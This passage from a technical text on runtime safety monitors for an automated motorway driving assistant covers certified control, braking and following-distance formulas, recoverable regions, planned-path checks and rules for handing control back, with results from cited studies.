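None of these sensors easily replaces the camera for lane keeping. Radar cannot detect paint, and lidar can only if the program uses the brightness of the reflections as well as their position. A hand-written camera program can search for bright, narrow stripes and fit a curve to them. This works on a well-marked motorway but fails when the paint has faded or another car covers it. A simple radar function cannot detect pedestrians at long range because they reflect far less of the signal than a car does.

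### Certified control

Plain Simplex backs up the controller but not perception, which in a car is the more complicated and error-prone part. Jackson and colleagues, at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and elsewhere, considered giving the fallback its own simplified sensing and concluded that this would not be enough.

A simplified substitute would have to meet three demands. It must be simple enough to verify. It must be "tolerant", meaning that it intervenes only when necessary. It must also be "sensitive", meaning that it prevents collisions, rather than only softening them, across a wide range of typical conditions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional design can meet any two of these demands but not all three. For example, a program that brakes as soon as a few laser points return from close range will brake for snowflakes, but one that waits for a tenth of the points to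 do so will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. Telling snow from motorcycles takes a filter, which makes the program harder to verify.

The lidar results weaken this argument but don't refute it. Bansal and colleagues' detector can be analyzed and missed nothing relevant, but only in clear weather. Their analysis also omits the steps that suppress false detections, where Jackson and colleagues expect the complexity to lie. For a supervised assistant, accepting somewhat lower sensitivity can avoid the conflict. Its fallback may brake late and sometimes only reduce the impact speed, because the driver is still responsible for braking earlier. The argument is much stronger at level 3.

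Their remedy, certified control, requires the primary channel to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains the sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the primary channel can select readings but cannot fabricate them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is an easier task because, as in Sha's sorting example, checking an answer is easier than finding one.

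For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points with the snowflakes already filtered out. Each point proves that the laser beam travelled unobstructed as far as the point. The monitor checks three things:

- no point is closer than the stopping distance;
- the points span the full width and height of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points stay below a set size.

If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues confirmed this reasoning with Z3, an automatic logic solver, for sets of up to 100 points. The controller took 2,162 lines of code including libraries, almost 70 times as many as the monitor. An earlier version of the work, *Certified Control* by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, used 82 lines for the monitor. Jackson and colleagues shortened it by having the primary channel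 sort the points in advance.

The researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When the researchers altered the primary channel so that it also discarded the points on thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the missing points left a gap and the monitor rejected the certificate.

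Chow and colleagues also built a certificate for lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines run parallel and the right distance apart, then compares them with edges and bright areas in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, it caught several wrong lane detections. Openpilot corrected them all within a few seconds, but that could be too late for the motorway assistant in a bend at 120 km/h. The check failed where a line had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. It also took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at that speed would travel 6 metres, though they thought a fast enough version was achievable.

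The guarantee also has gaps. One setting that Chow and colleagues describe rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, their stopping distance for 70 mph (113 km/h). That covers a car but not a motorcycle. The lidar certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A bug in the primary channel can produce a bad certificate for a safe action, causing the monitor to intervene unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky, as sudden braking on a motorway is.

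The method also requires the primary channel to submit explicit evidence for its actions, such as lane lines or obstacle distances, which an end-to-end steering network does not produce. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) calls the lane-line results promising but says it is uncertain whether the method can be used to recognise signs and objects, and sets out to test it on trains.

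Moreover, certified control replaces the monitor's perception but not the fallback. If the monitor rejects a certificate, or the primary channel crashes and sends none, something still has to stop the car from 33.3 m/s. The motorway assistant therefore keeps its own radar. It can still use the lane check and store the last lane lines that passed, which give the fallback the road's path for the next few dozen metres.

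### Braking to a standstill

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake at a constant rate. At a deceleration a, a car with speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers

s = v²/(2a)

The table shows the results for an initial speed of 33.3 m/s. The last column uses the earlier formula for a car that continues straight in a 1,000-metre bend, with the stopping distance in place of vt.

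| Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Sideways offset without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 16.7 s | 278 m | 39 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8.3 s | 139 m | 9.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4.2 s | 69 m | 2.4 m |

The fallback must therefore keep the car in its lane until it stops. With the steering frozen, the car reaches the lane marking after about 43 metres however hard it brakes, and even an emergency stop takes 69 metres. Even on a straight road, a car that points one degree away from the lane's direction when the steering freezes drifts 2.4 metres during a stop at 4 m/s². Gentle braking is easier on the driver and on following traffic, but the camera, steering motor and power supply have to keep working four times as long. If the fallback can no longer detect the markings during a gentle stop, it can brake harder, because the stored lane lines then have to cover a much shorter distance.

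For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the emergency rule fits on one line. Brake fully when

d ≤ v²/(2a) + vτ + m

where τ is the delay before the brakes act and m a safety margin. With 8 m/s², 0.2 seconds and 5 metres, the fallback brakes at 81 metres. A vehicle ahead that is still moving needs a different formula, because it also covers ground while it brakes.

The rule needs a realistic value for a. If the tyres can achieve only 5 m/s² on a wet road but the fallback uses 8 m/s², it still starts braking at 81 metres and hits the stopped car at about 69 km/h. Using 5 m/s² whenever the wipers are on moves the braking point out to 123 metres. This is crude, but an engineer can explain it, and if the radar detects the obstacle at 150 metres, it leaves 0.8 seconds to confirm the detection before braking.

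A more elaborate fallback adjusts to the road. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) controls speed through the anti-lock brakes and traction control, and updates its mathematical model of the car from short stretches of sensor data while driving. It was tested successfully on AutoRally, a research vehicle, but steering and a full-size car were left for later work. Because such a fallback learns as it drives, engineers cannot check one fixed rule in advance, which makes it unsuitable for the motorway assistant.

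Proofs have advanced furthest for braking and accelerating along the lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for keeping safe distances. It proves the lengthwise rules safe and automatically translates them into code for which the proof still holds. It leaves the sideways rules open. The lengthwise proof does not simply carry over to them, because a car must stop before it can reverse but can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

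### The velocity-obstacle controller of Simplex-Drive

Braking in the lane is not always the best response, and a fallback that can also swerve or abandon a lane change needs a way to choose among many possible movements. One established method uses velocity obstacles. For each nearby object, the controller calculates which combinations of speed and direction would make the vehicle collide with it within a set time if the object kept its current velocity. The controller then chooses from the remaining combinations.

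If a stopped car is 100 metres ahead, the time limit is five seconds and the two cars' centres must be 2 metres apart sideways to pass, the car may not drive straight on at more than about 20 m/s. At 33.3 m/s, the controller can instead avoid the stopped car by moving sideways at 0.67 m/s or more, unless a vehicle in the next lane prevents this. Real cars cannot change velocity instantly. Slowing from 33.3 to 20 m/s takes 1.7 seconds even at 8 m/s², so the designer must also exclude velocities that the car cannot reach in time.

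Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) use such a controller as the fallback in Simplex-Drive, a design they describe in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. The primary channel is a network trained by deep reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error with rewards. A verified "mode management unit" serves as the monitor. Chen and colleagues formally prove that the design is correct and test it in simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that the car always stayed safe, even when the learned controller might have led it out of the safe range, and that driving performance did not suffer.

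Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested an adapted Simplex baseline of this kind in another motorway simulation. They fed the car faulty route commands, such as one that skipped a required checkpoint. In 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time, the same as with no fallback, because the baseline responded to collision risks but could not check the route. With Tsai and Hariri's own monitor, which also predicts whether the mission is still achievable, the car completed its mission 73 per cent of the time. This limitation hardly affects the motorway assistant, which chooses no route, but it shows that a simple fallback protects only against the kinds of fault it can detect.

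The larger problem with using velocity obstacles is sensing. The controller needs the position and velocity of every nearby vehicle, including those behind and alongside. A simulation can supply these without error. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), for example, the fallback is a rule-based planner that receives a detailed map and the true positions of all road users. Such an experiment can show that the switching and the manoeuvre work, but it doesn't test the sensing, which is the hardest part to build on a real car.

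Adding goals makes the fallback more capable but less simple. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design with two fallbacks for pulling over and includes a mathematical safety proof. The upper fallback tries to reach the stopping place safely, while the lower one only avoids collisions. In one simulated run, the car was travelling at 14 m/s among others at 10 m/s, with its stopping place 180 metres ahead. The upper fallback soon took control, accelerated and merged in front of another car. The lower one took over while a vehicle braked, then returned control. Speeding up to merge is safe only if the fallback has correct information about the surrounding traffic. The motorway assistant's fallback stays in its lane, so it needs neither this design nor velocity obstacles.

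### Path trackers behind a learned controller

To stay in the lane, the fallback needs a path tracker, a program that steers along a given line. Pure pursuit is among the simplest. It picks a point on the path a fixed distance L ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads there. If the point is y metres to the side of the car's current heading, the arc has the curvature

κ = 2y/L²

and the sideways acceleration is v²κ. With L at 33.3 metres, one second ahead at 120 km/h, a car that is half a metre off centre on a straight road gets a correction of 1 m/s². Halving L quadruples this to 4 m/s², which exceeds the 3 m/s² that Regulation 171 generally allows. In a 1,000-metre bend, following the lane already takes 1.1 m/s², so the final limit on the steering command leaves 1.9 for corrections.

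In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used pure pursuit as the fallback for a learned controller on a delivery robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path on a two-metre-wide pavement. The learned controller could drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback could drive at up to 0.5 m/s and steered towards a point on the path one metre ahead.

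To find out where the fallback could be trusted, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths each, for a total of 1,190,700 runs. A run counted as stable if the robot came within 10 centimetres of the path and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds. Some runs never settled. In one, the robot started half a metre from the path at an angle of 4.5 degrees and kept swinging from side to side, partly because the look-ahead distance was fixed. They limited the trusted range accordingly and calculated that the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres after a switchover.

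They then drove a square course with sharp corners in simulation, 30 times with each controller, including a second learned controller whose training they had deliberately stopped early.

| Controller on the square course | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Fully trained controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained controller with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
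| Partly trained controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Partly trained controller with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The fallback kept both learned controllers within the one-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But the largest deviation was well above the calculated 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues explain that the sharp corners created situations their simulations had not covered, despite the number of runs. On this course, the learned controller with the fallback was practically no faster than pure pursuit alone and strayed further from the path. On a gently curving course it did better, averaging 0.543 m/s against 0.498.

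Results from a slow robot that can turn on the spot are poor evidence for a car at 33.3 m/s, where steering delays matter far more. The method carries over if the simulated paths include the most difficult conditions the car could meet on the road. Including these is easier on a motorway, where design standards limit how tightly bends can curve.

Jäger and colleagues also point to a trade-off in the choice of tracker. A newer variant, regulated pure pursuit, adapts its speed and look-ahead distance to the path, but the published stability analysis covers only the plain version, and only when the vehicle is close to the path. The motorway assistant can use the plain version with a fixed look-ahead of 33 metres for the whole stop, because in a steady bend the arc to the point ahead coincides with the lane's curve.

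Braking and steering still have to share the tyres' grip, so the last step of the loop must limit the two commands together. If a wet road allows 5 m/s² in total and a steering correction uses 3, then 4 remain for braking, because the two forces act at right angles and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The fallback should give steering its share first. Braking at 4 instead of 5 m/s² adds 28 metres to the stopping distance, but it reduces the risk that the car slides out of its lane and hits traffic outside it.

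## Deciding when the fallback takes over and when it hands back

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. At 120 km/h, the motorway assistant's fallback needs 76 metres to stop behind a stationary car, including the brake delay. If it takes over at 50 metres, it hits the stationary car at about 74 km/h. If it takes over at 140 metres, it brakes hard although the primary channel and the driver still had almost two seconds to react.

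An intervention is missed if the fallback takes over too late or not at all, and false if the situation did not require the switchover or braking. Switching earlier reduces missed interventions but causes more false ones, so the monitor should switch as late as it safely can. To do this, it has to recalculate many times a second whether the fallback could still handle the situation.

### The recoverable region

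The recoverable region is the set of all states from which the fallback can keep the car safe. A state is the list of values that matter for the task, such as speed, distance to the car ahead and position in the lane. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues give the example of a small ground vehicle whose fallback only brakes, so a state is recoverable if the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The region must contain no unsafe state, and the fallback, once in control, must never take the vehicle out of it.

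The monitor applies this test to the primary channel's next command, and the fallback takes over if the command would take the car out of the region within one time step. Phan and colleagues list three ways to check this. The monitor can shrink the region by the most that the state can change in one step, and switch as soon as the car leaves the smaller region. If it can predict the car's response exactly, it can simulate the step. Otherwise it can calculate every state that the car might reach in that step and check that all of them are inside the region.

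Shrinking the region is the simplest option and has little downside for the motorway assistant. In one cycle, the car travels 1.7 metres and, if it accelerates at 2 m/s², its braking distance grows by 0.4 metres. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback about 2 metres plus the radar's distance error before the edge of the region.

The region also limits how fast the car can drift sideways. In a 1,000-metre bend, the fallback has 1.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration left for steering corrections, and a centred car is about 0.9 metres from each line. If the switchover takes 0.2 seconds, the fallback can keep a centred car in its lane when it drifts at up to 1.5 m/s, which means it is pointing 2.6 degrees away from the lane's direction. If the car is already half a metre off centre, the limit falls to about 0.9 m/s.

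The two limits interact because braking and cornering share the tyres' grip. A car at both limits in that bend has to brake at 8 m/s² while cornering at 3 m/s², which takes 8.5 m/s² of grip. If the tyres provide only 8 m/s², the fallback can brake at only 7.4 m/s² while steering, and the stopping distance grows from 69 to 75 metres. A monitor that checked each limit separately would switch to the fallback too late in this case.

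The region depends on the fallback and the car, not on the primary channel. Better brakes, a faster switchover and a fallback that can swerve all enlarge it. A larger region lets the primary channel drive undisturbed for longer, so a very simple fallback can cause more interventions than a slightly more capable one.

### A fixed formula for the following distance

For a stopped car, the region's edge is the braking rule from the previous section. For a moving car ahead, the usual formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the safe-distance rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. Their formula covers a bad case: the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and the car behind keeps accelerating for a moment before it brakes too. The minimum gap is

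d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

where

- d is the gap between the two cars, from bumper to bumper;
- v is the speed of the car behind, here the one with the assistant;
- v_lead is the speed of the car ahead;
- ρ is the reaction time, from the moment the car ahead starts braking until the fallback's brakes act;
- a is the highest acceleration that the primary channel might command during that time;
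- b is the deceleration at which the fallback then brakes;
- b_lead is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead.

The first two terms give the distance covered during the reaction time. The third is the braking distance from the speed reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. A negative result counts as zero.

The table shows the formula's results at 33.3 m/s with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². In the last row, the car ahead is stationary, so its braking distance is zero.

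| | Fallback brakes at 4 m/s² | Fallback brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the reaction time | 16.9 m | 16.9 m |
| Own braking distance | 147.3 m | 73.7 m |
| Braking distance of the car ahead | 69.4 m | 69.4 m |
| Minimum gap, both cars at 33.3 m/s | about 95 m | about 21 m |
| Minimum gap to a stopped car | about 164 m | about 91 m |

A gap of 95 metres corresponds to 2.8 seconds at this speed. Drivers often follow more closely than that, so a fallback limited to gentle braking would intervene in normal traffic. It also could not be relied on to stop behind a stationary car, because it would need 164 metres and the radar's range is 150. With hard braking, the minimum gap falls to 21 metres, or 0.6 seconds, and a primary channel that keeps a normal distance stays well above it. The monitor should therefore assume braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, even though the fallback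 brakes at 4 m/s² when it is only stopping the car for an unresponsive driver.

A wet road increases the minimum gap less than a difference in grip between the two cars does. If both cars can brake at only 5 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 21 to 24 metres. If the assistant's car can brake at 5 m/s² and the car ahead at 8, because the car ahead has better tyres or is on a drier stretch, the gap has to be 65 metres. The fallback cannot measure the other car's tyres, so b_lead remains an assumption, and a cautious value makes the assistant leave a larger gap behind every car.

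The reaction time is a design choice too. Half a second allows 0.3 seconds for the radar to detect that the car ahead is braking and 0.2 seconds for the fallback's brakes to act. That is enough for a car the radar has been tracking for a while. A newly detected obstacle needs longer, because the eight readings that confirm it take at least 0.4 seconds.

Suppose another driver moves into the lane 15 metres ahead at the same speed. The gap is now too small, although nobody is braking. Full braking would be a false intervention and would endanger the cars behind. Slowing by 2 m/s makes the gap sufficient almost immediately, because it reduces the required gap to about 12 metres. The fallback can therefore ease off if the gap is too small but stable, and brake fully if the car ahead is also slowing down.

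*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of RSS as keeping the automated car from being the legal cause of an accident. A car can obey the rules and still be hit from behind. Fu and colleagues also point out that, as a practical advantage, such a check blocks a dangerous command without having to find out what the planner got wrong.

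### Computing the region in advance

The formula is short because braking in a lane is simple. When the fallback also has to steer along a winding road, a computer can search for the recoverable region instead. The search in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small set of harmless states and a mathematical model of the vehicle under the fallback's control. A program calculates every state the vehicle can reach in the next control cycle, then every state reachable from those, until no new states appear. If none of the collected states is unsafe, they form a recoverable region, because the fallback can keep the vehicle in this set indefinitely.

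An exact calculation is impossible in general, so the program overestimates what the vehicle might do. This is cautious, but it makes the proven region smaller than the true safe region, so the monitor switches to the fallback too often. Maderbacher and colleagues, at Graz University of Technology and other Austrian institutes, therefore extend the region at run time. When the primary channel is about to leave it, the program tries to prove that the fallback would also be safe from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state and those that follow from it to the region, and the primary channel stays in control. If the proof fails, the program can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region and add it to the fallback as a patch.

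They tested this in simulation on simplified versions of two Formula 1 circuits, Spielberg and Silverstone. The fallback steered the car to the middle of the track, turned it parallel to the road and stopped. The first laps required many proofs because the racing line ran close to the edge of the track, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Larger extensions involved a trade-off. When the program tried to prove a larger area around each new state, the number of successful extensions over 7.5 laps fell from 2,945 to 803, but more attempts failed and the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123.

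Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Checking a command against the finished region took about 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 33 centimetres. Extending the region took up to a second, during which the car travels up to 33 metres. Ten laps with patching took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend running these laps in a simulator before deployment. For slower computers, they suggest switching to the fallback at first, proving the new state later and using the result from then on.

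The simulated car was far simpler than a real one, as it could change speed instantly and point in only 36 directions, 10 degrees apart. At 33.3 m/s, a 10-degree error means drifting sideways at 5.8 m/s, almost four times the drift the motorway fallback can correct. A usable model would need much finer steps and more variables, which would lengthen the calculation. Extending the region while the car is being driven would also make two cars of the same model switch to the fallback at different points, which an approval authority would have to accept. A manufacturer could instead collect the critical states from test drives, run the proofs at the factory and ship the same enlarged region in every car.

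### Checking each planned path

Many learned planners output a path for the next few seconds, and a monitor can check each path before the car follows it. If the primary channel is already steering around a stopped car, the monitor can confirm that the planned path is clear, whereas a fixed rule based only on the distance ahead would trigger braking anyway.

A check of the planned path has to cover more than collisions. Popp's doctoral thesis at TU Darmstadt, *Simultaner Safety-Check von Trajektorien beim Automatisierten Fahren im Urbanen Verkehr* (2023), attributes unsafe paths to poor planning, a wrong picture of the surroundings, and failed sensors or programs. Popp's module therefore tests whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path agrees with the previous one and whether it leads towards an object. It also compares the planner's list of objects with lidar points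 and radar echoes to find missing objects. In an emergency, it either brakes along a known path or brakes and swerves along a new one. Popp tested the module in a Volkswagen Passat, on a test track and in public traffic.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a shared path check contributes. The system, built mainly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines two planners. FlowDrive* is a learned planner with some hand-written processing of its output. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that generates 15 candidate paths from five speeds and three positions in the lane, then picks the best. At every time step, each planner proposes a path, and the shared check rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds if all other road users kept their current speed and direction. If both paths pass, a formula scores them for safety, progress and comfort,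 and the car follows the better one. If both fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², and this emergency stop does not have to pass the check.

The test used 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic. The scenarios included turns at junctions, lane changes and waiting for pedestrians, and the other vehicles reacted to the tested car. Le Large and colleagues counted the collisions that were the tested car's fault under the benchmark's rules, and measured the share of time steps in which the system triggered emergency braking.

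| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, every check removed | 40 | – |
| Rule-based planner with its own check | 25 | 0.16% |
| Learned planner with its own check | 25 | 0.29% |
| Rule-based planner with the shared check | 17 | 0.14% |
| Learned planner with the shared check | 15 | 0.31% |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 0.12% |

The check alone reduced collisions from 40 to 16. It did better than the planners' built-in checks because those worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. The differences between 15, 16 and 17 collisions are too small to show any benefit from adding a second planner. The second planner did reduce emergency stops, because when one planner proposed a dangerous path, the other usually had a safe one. The overall driving score also rose to 94.2 out of 100, compared with 93.4 for the learned planner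 alone and 92.4 for the rule-based planner alone under the same check.

Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 remaining collisions. In five, the scenario began with a collision already happening or unavoidable. Another five involved flickering or nonexistent objects in the recorded data. In two, the other vehicle caused the crash but the benchmark attributed it to the tested car. The other four came from limits of the check, because either a road user changed speed or direction, or the recorded positions were inaccurate.

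Mosaic supports using a simple check on a learned planner, but a motorway assistant could not adopt it unchanged. The check's two-second horizon is too short at 120 km/h. A car driving at constant speed would fail the check only 67 metres before a stopped vehicle and, with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, would hit that vehicle at about 44 km/h. The straight-line stop would take the car out of its lane in a bend. The check also used the same recorded objects as the planners, so the benchmark could not show what happens when the primary channel fails to detect a car.

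The horizon is the easiest of these problems to fix. The monitor can combine the path with the recoverable region by following the planned path for one cycle, then calculating whether the fallback could still stop the car from there. It has to predict what the primary channel will do only for that cycle, because the rest of the calculation covers the fallback's own manoeuvre.

At ten steps a second, 0.12 per cent of time steps is about four seconds of emergency braking per hour. The scenarios were harder than average driving, but emergency braking at this rate affects comfort as well as safety.

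### What the monitor can look at

Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which test cars in California had to stop driving themselves. Performance limitations were the cause five times as often as faults, so a monitor that checks only for faults would miss most problems. The monitor can detect performance limitations by examining the primary channel's output, its input or, in some newer models, the explanations generated with its decisions.

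Checks on the output are the most direct, because they test what the car is about to do, but they can fail when the car's picture of its surroundings is wrong. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports simulated drives with unusual obstacles, in which the learned driving function caused an average of 0.445 collisions per route. A rule-based path check cut this to 0.095. The share of routes completed successfully fell slightly, from 63 to 60 per cent, because the car often stopped and had no other way forward. When a separate detection module corrected the list of objects used by the check, collisions fell to 0.05 per route and 74 per cent of routes succeeded. That module combined camera, lidar and a large vision-language model, so it was not a simple fallback, but the result shows how much a check gains from better information about the scene.

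The same experiments tested braking according to RSS on a smaller set of routes. The driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the success rate fell from 64 to 56 per cent. A car that only brakes cannot get past an obstacle blocking its lane. This matters less for a supervised assistant, whose driver can steer around the obstacle.

Fu and colleagues propose a broader output check called Daruma, for cars with several complete driving systems. Each system checks the others' planned paths against its own perception of the road. If one system plans a path through a spot where another detects a car, confidence in both falls, and an arbiter selects the system with the best safety score. A majority vote would not work because two systems can choose different paths that are both right, such as passing an obstacle on opposite sides. Fu and colleagues left the comparison algorithm and its evaluation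 to future work. The motorway assistant uses a much smaller version of this idea when it checks the network's speed command against the radar.

Checks on the input look for sensor data unlike the training data. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress normal camera images and restore them. It restores unfamiliar images badly, so a large error raises an alarm. But an unfamiliar image, such as one of an oddly painted lorry, may be harmless, and the network can misjudge an ordinary one. Simpler input checks look for a specific fault. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) detects a blocked camera by looking for connected black areas that cover more than a tenth of the image.

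Some newer driving models output a short explanation with each path, for example that the car should slow down for a red light. A monitor can then check whether the path matches the explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this on 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model by NVIDIA. Human annotators judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because they described something that was not there. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, 26 did not match their explanation, and 7 of those were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

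Yu and colleagues then compared several monitors on these 100 plans, 9 of which were unsafe, and on 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. The reasoning monitors used a language or decision model to judge the plans, and this model also received the path's position relative to the lane. The proximity monitor raised an alarm if any road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

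| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera input, basic autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Camera input, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Proximity | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Stated reasoning, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Stated reasoning, judged by Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The reasoning monitors found the most unsafe plans, but the comparison favours them because humans had already removed the unreliable explanations, which a car would have to do by itself. The input and proximity monitors were also basic, and Yu and colleagues did not include a full check of the planned path. Nine unsafe plans is a very small sample. Even the best reasoning monitor missed dangerous plans that matched their explanations. It also raised false alarms on a fifth of the safe plans, which would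 mean constant false alarms with a model that produces ten plans a second.

Planning time is another problem. Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, took 0.1 seconds per plan, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 3.4 metres. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which generates text, took 3.75 seconds, during which the same car travels 125 metres. By then the car in the running example would have hit the obstacle.

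Waiting for a second alarm removes many false ones. With a small language model as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that pointed to a real mismatch from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88 to 60 per cent. At ten plans a second, the car travels only 3.3 metres during the wait, so the missed mismatches are a bigger drawback than the delay.

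Different alarms can therefore trigger different responses in the motorway assistant. If the radar shows that the gap is about to fall below the minimum, or the car is about to leave the recoverable region sideways, the fallback acts at once. If the camera is blocked or the primary channel stops sending commands, the fallback takes over and warns the driver. If the image is unfamiliar, the assistant only asks the driver to watch the road. The assistant cannot use a reasoning check, because its network outputs steering and speed commands without an explanation.

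### Handing control back

Early Simplex designs never returned control to the complex controller. Phan and colleagues explain that the monitor treated this controller as a black box, and nobody could correct it after it issued a dangerous command. It might therefore issue the same command again as soon as it regained control. In a factory, engineers could replace the faulty software with a better version, but under the same rule in a car, a single false intervention would end the assistance for the rest of the journey, and an unresponsive driver would end up stationary on the motorway.

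The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues designed for learned controllers, returns control to the network and also tries to correct what triggered the fallback. While the fallback drives, the network keeps calculating commands in shadow mode, which means they are not executed. A simulation predicts where each command would have taken the vehicle. If that is outside the recoverable region, the network receives a penalty and a training program immediately adjusts the network's parameters.

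Phan and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to test whether the penalty helps. They trained some networks by replacing every dangerous command with a safe one and letting the network learn only from the replacement. After a million training steps, these networks issued a dangerous command in each of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own dangerous commands issued none. A network that trains with its fallback switched on may therefore never learn to avoid the commands the fallback rejects, unless the training data include them.

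A production car should not retrain its network while driving, because nobody would have tested the retrained network. The manufacturer can instead collect the rejected commands and use them for the next software version. Phan and colleagues give two rules for returning control that need no retraining. The first simulates the network's driving for a set number of steps and returns control if the monitor would not intervene during that time. The second returns control once the vehicle is a set distance inside the switching boundary. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference. Neither rule weakens the safety guarantee, because the monitor can always take control away from the network again.

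Luo and colleagues use a more elaborate look-ahead for a simulated car in city traffic. To decide whether to take control from the learned function, their system compares only the immediate collision risk and speed of the two controllers, because this decision must be fast. Before returning control, it simulates many possible futures with changing weather, traffic and sensor failures. It can take longer over this because the car is already in the safer mode. Each earlier switch counts against another return, but never against a takeover. The system does not return control at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

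They compared this look-ahead version with a one-way version that never returned control and a short-sighted one that returned it whenever the learned function looked better at that moment. On two of four tracks, the look-ahead version had a shorter median travel time than the one-way version (362 seconds instead of 565, and 106 instead of 146), while the median safety score stayed at its maximum. The short-sighted version returned control more often than the look-ahead version on all four tracks, with 4.5 returns per run instead of 2.4 on one of them. When cameras failed temporarily, it also failed to complete the tracks far more often than the other versions, so returning control too readily can undo the benefit of the fallback.

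The most obvious symptom is rapid switching between the main controller and the fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks, where the main controller kept adding too much water. With the tanks nearly full, the fallback repeatedly closed the valve and the main controller reopened it.

The same would happen on the motorway if the fallback took over and handed back at the same boundary. Suppose the car follows another at 33.3 m/s and the gap shrinks to the minimum of 21 metres. The fallback brakes at 8 m/s² for one cycle of 0.05 seconds, which reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s and the required gap by 1.9 metres. The gap now counts as safe, so the primary channel takes over, accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches the boundary again 0.2 seconds later. By this calculation, the fallback would brake four times a second.

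A margin and a delay prevent this. The fallback might return control only after the gap has exceeded the minimum by 15 metres for two seconds. If it slows the car to 2 m/s below the speed of the car ahead, the minimum gap falls to about 12 metres and the actual gap grows by 2 metres a second. The actual gap reaches the 15-metre margin after roughly three seconds, and the primary channel resumes two seconds later. During the wait, the primary channel runs in shadow mode, and each of its last 40 commands must pass the monitor's check. This check replaces Phan and colleagues' look-ahead simulation, which would be hard to run for a network that steers from camera images because the computer would have to generate the camera's future images.

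The margin must apply only when the fallback hands back control. If the monitor also waited two seconds before taking control, the car would travel 67 metres in the meantime.

Whether the primary channel should regain control depends on why the fallback took over. If the fallback intervened briefly because of another car, the primary channel can resume once these conditions hold. If a camera was blocked, the primary channel can resume once the camera is clear and its picture has been stable for some time. If the primary channel's computer has crashed, or the monitor has intervened twice within a few minutes, the fault may still be there, so the fallback keeps control until the driver takes over. The assistant then stays off until a self-test at the next start of the car. Under Regulation 171, the driver decides whether control returns after a stop by the emergency brake.

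## Keeping the two channels from failing together

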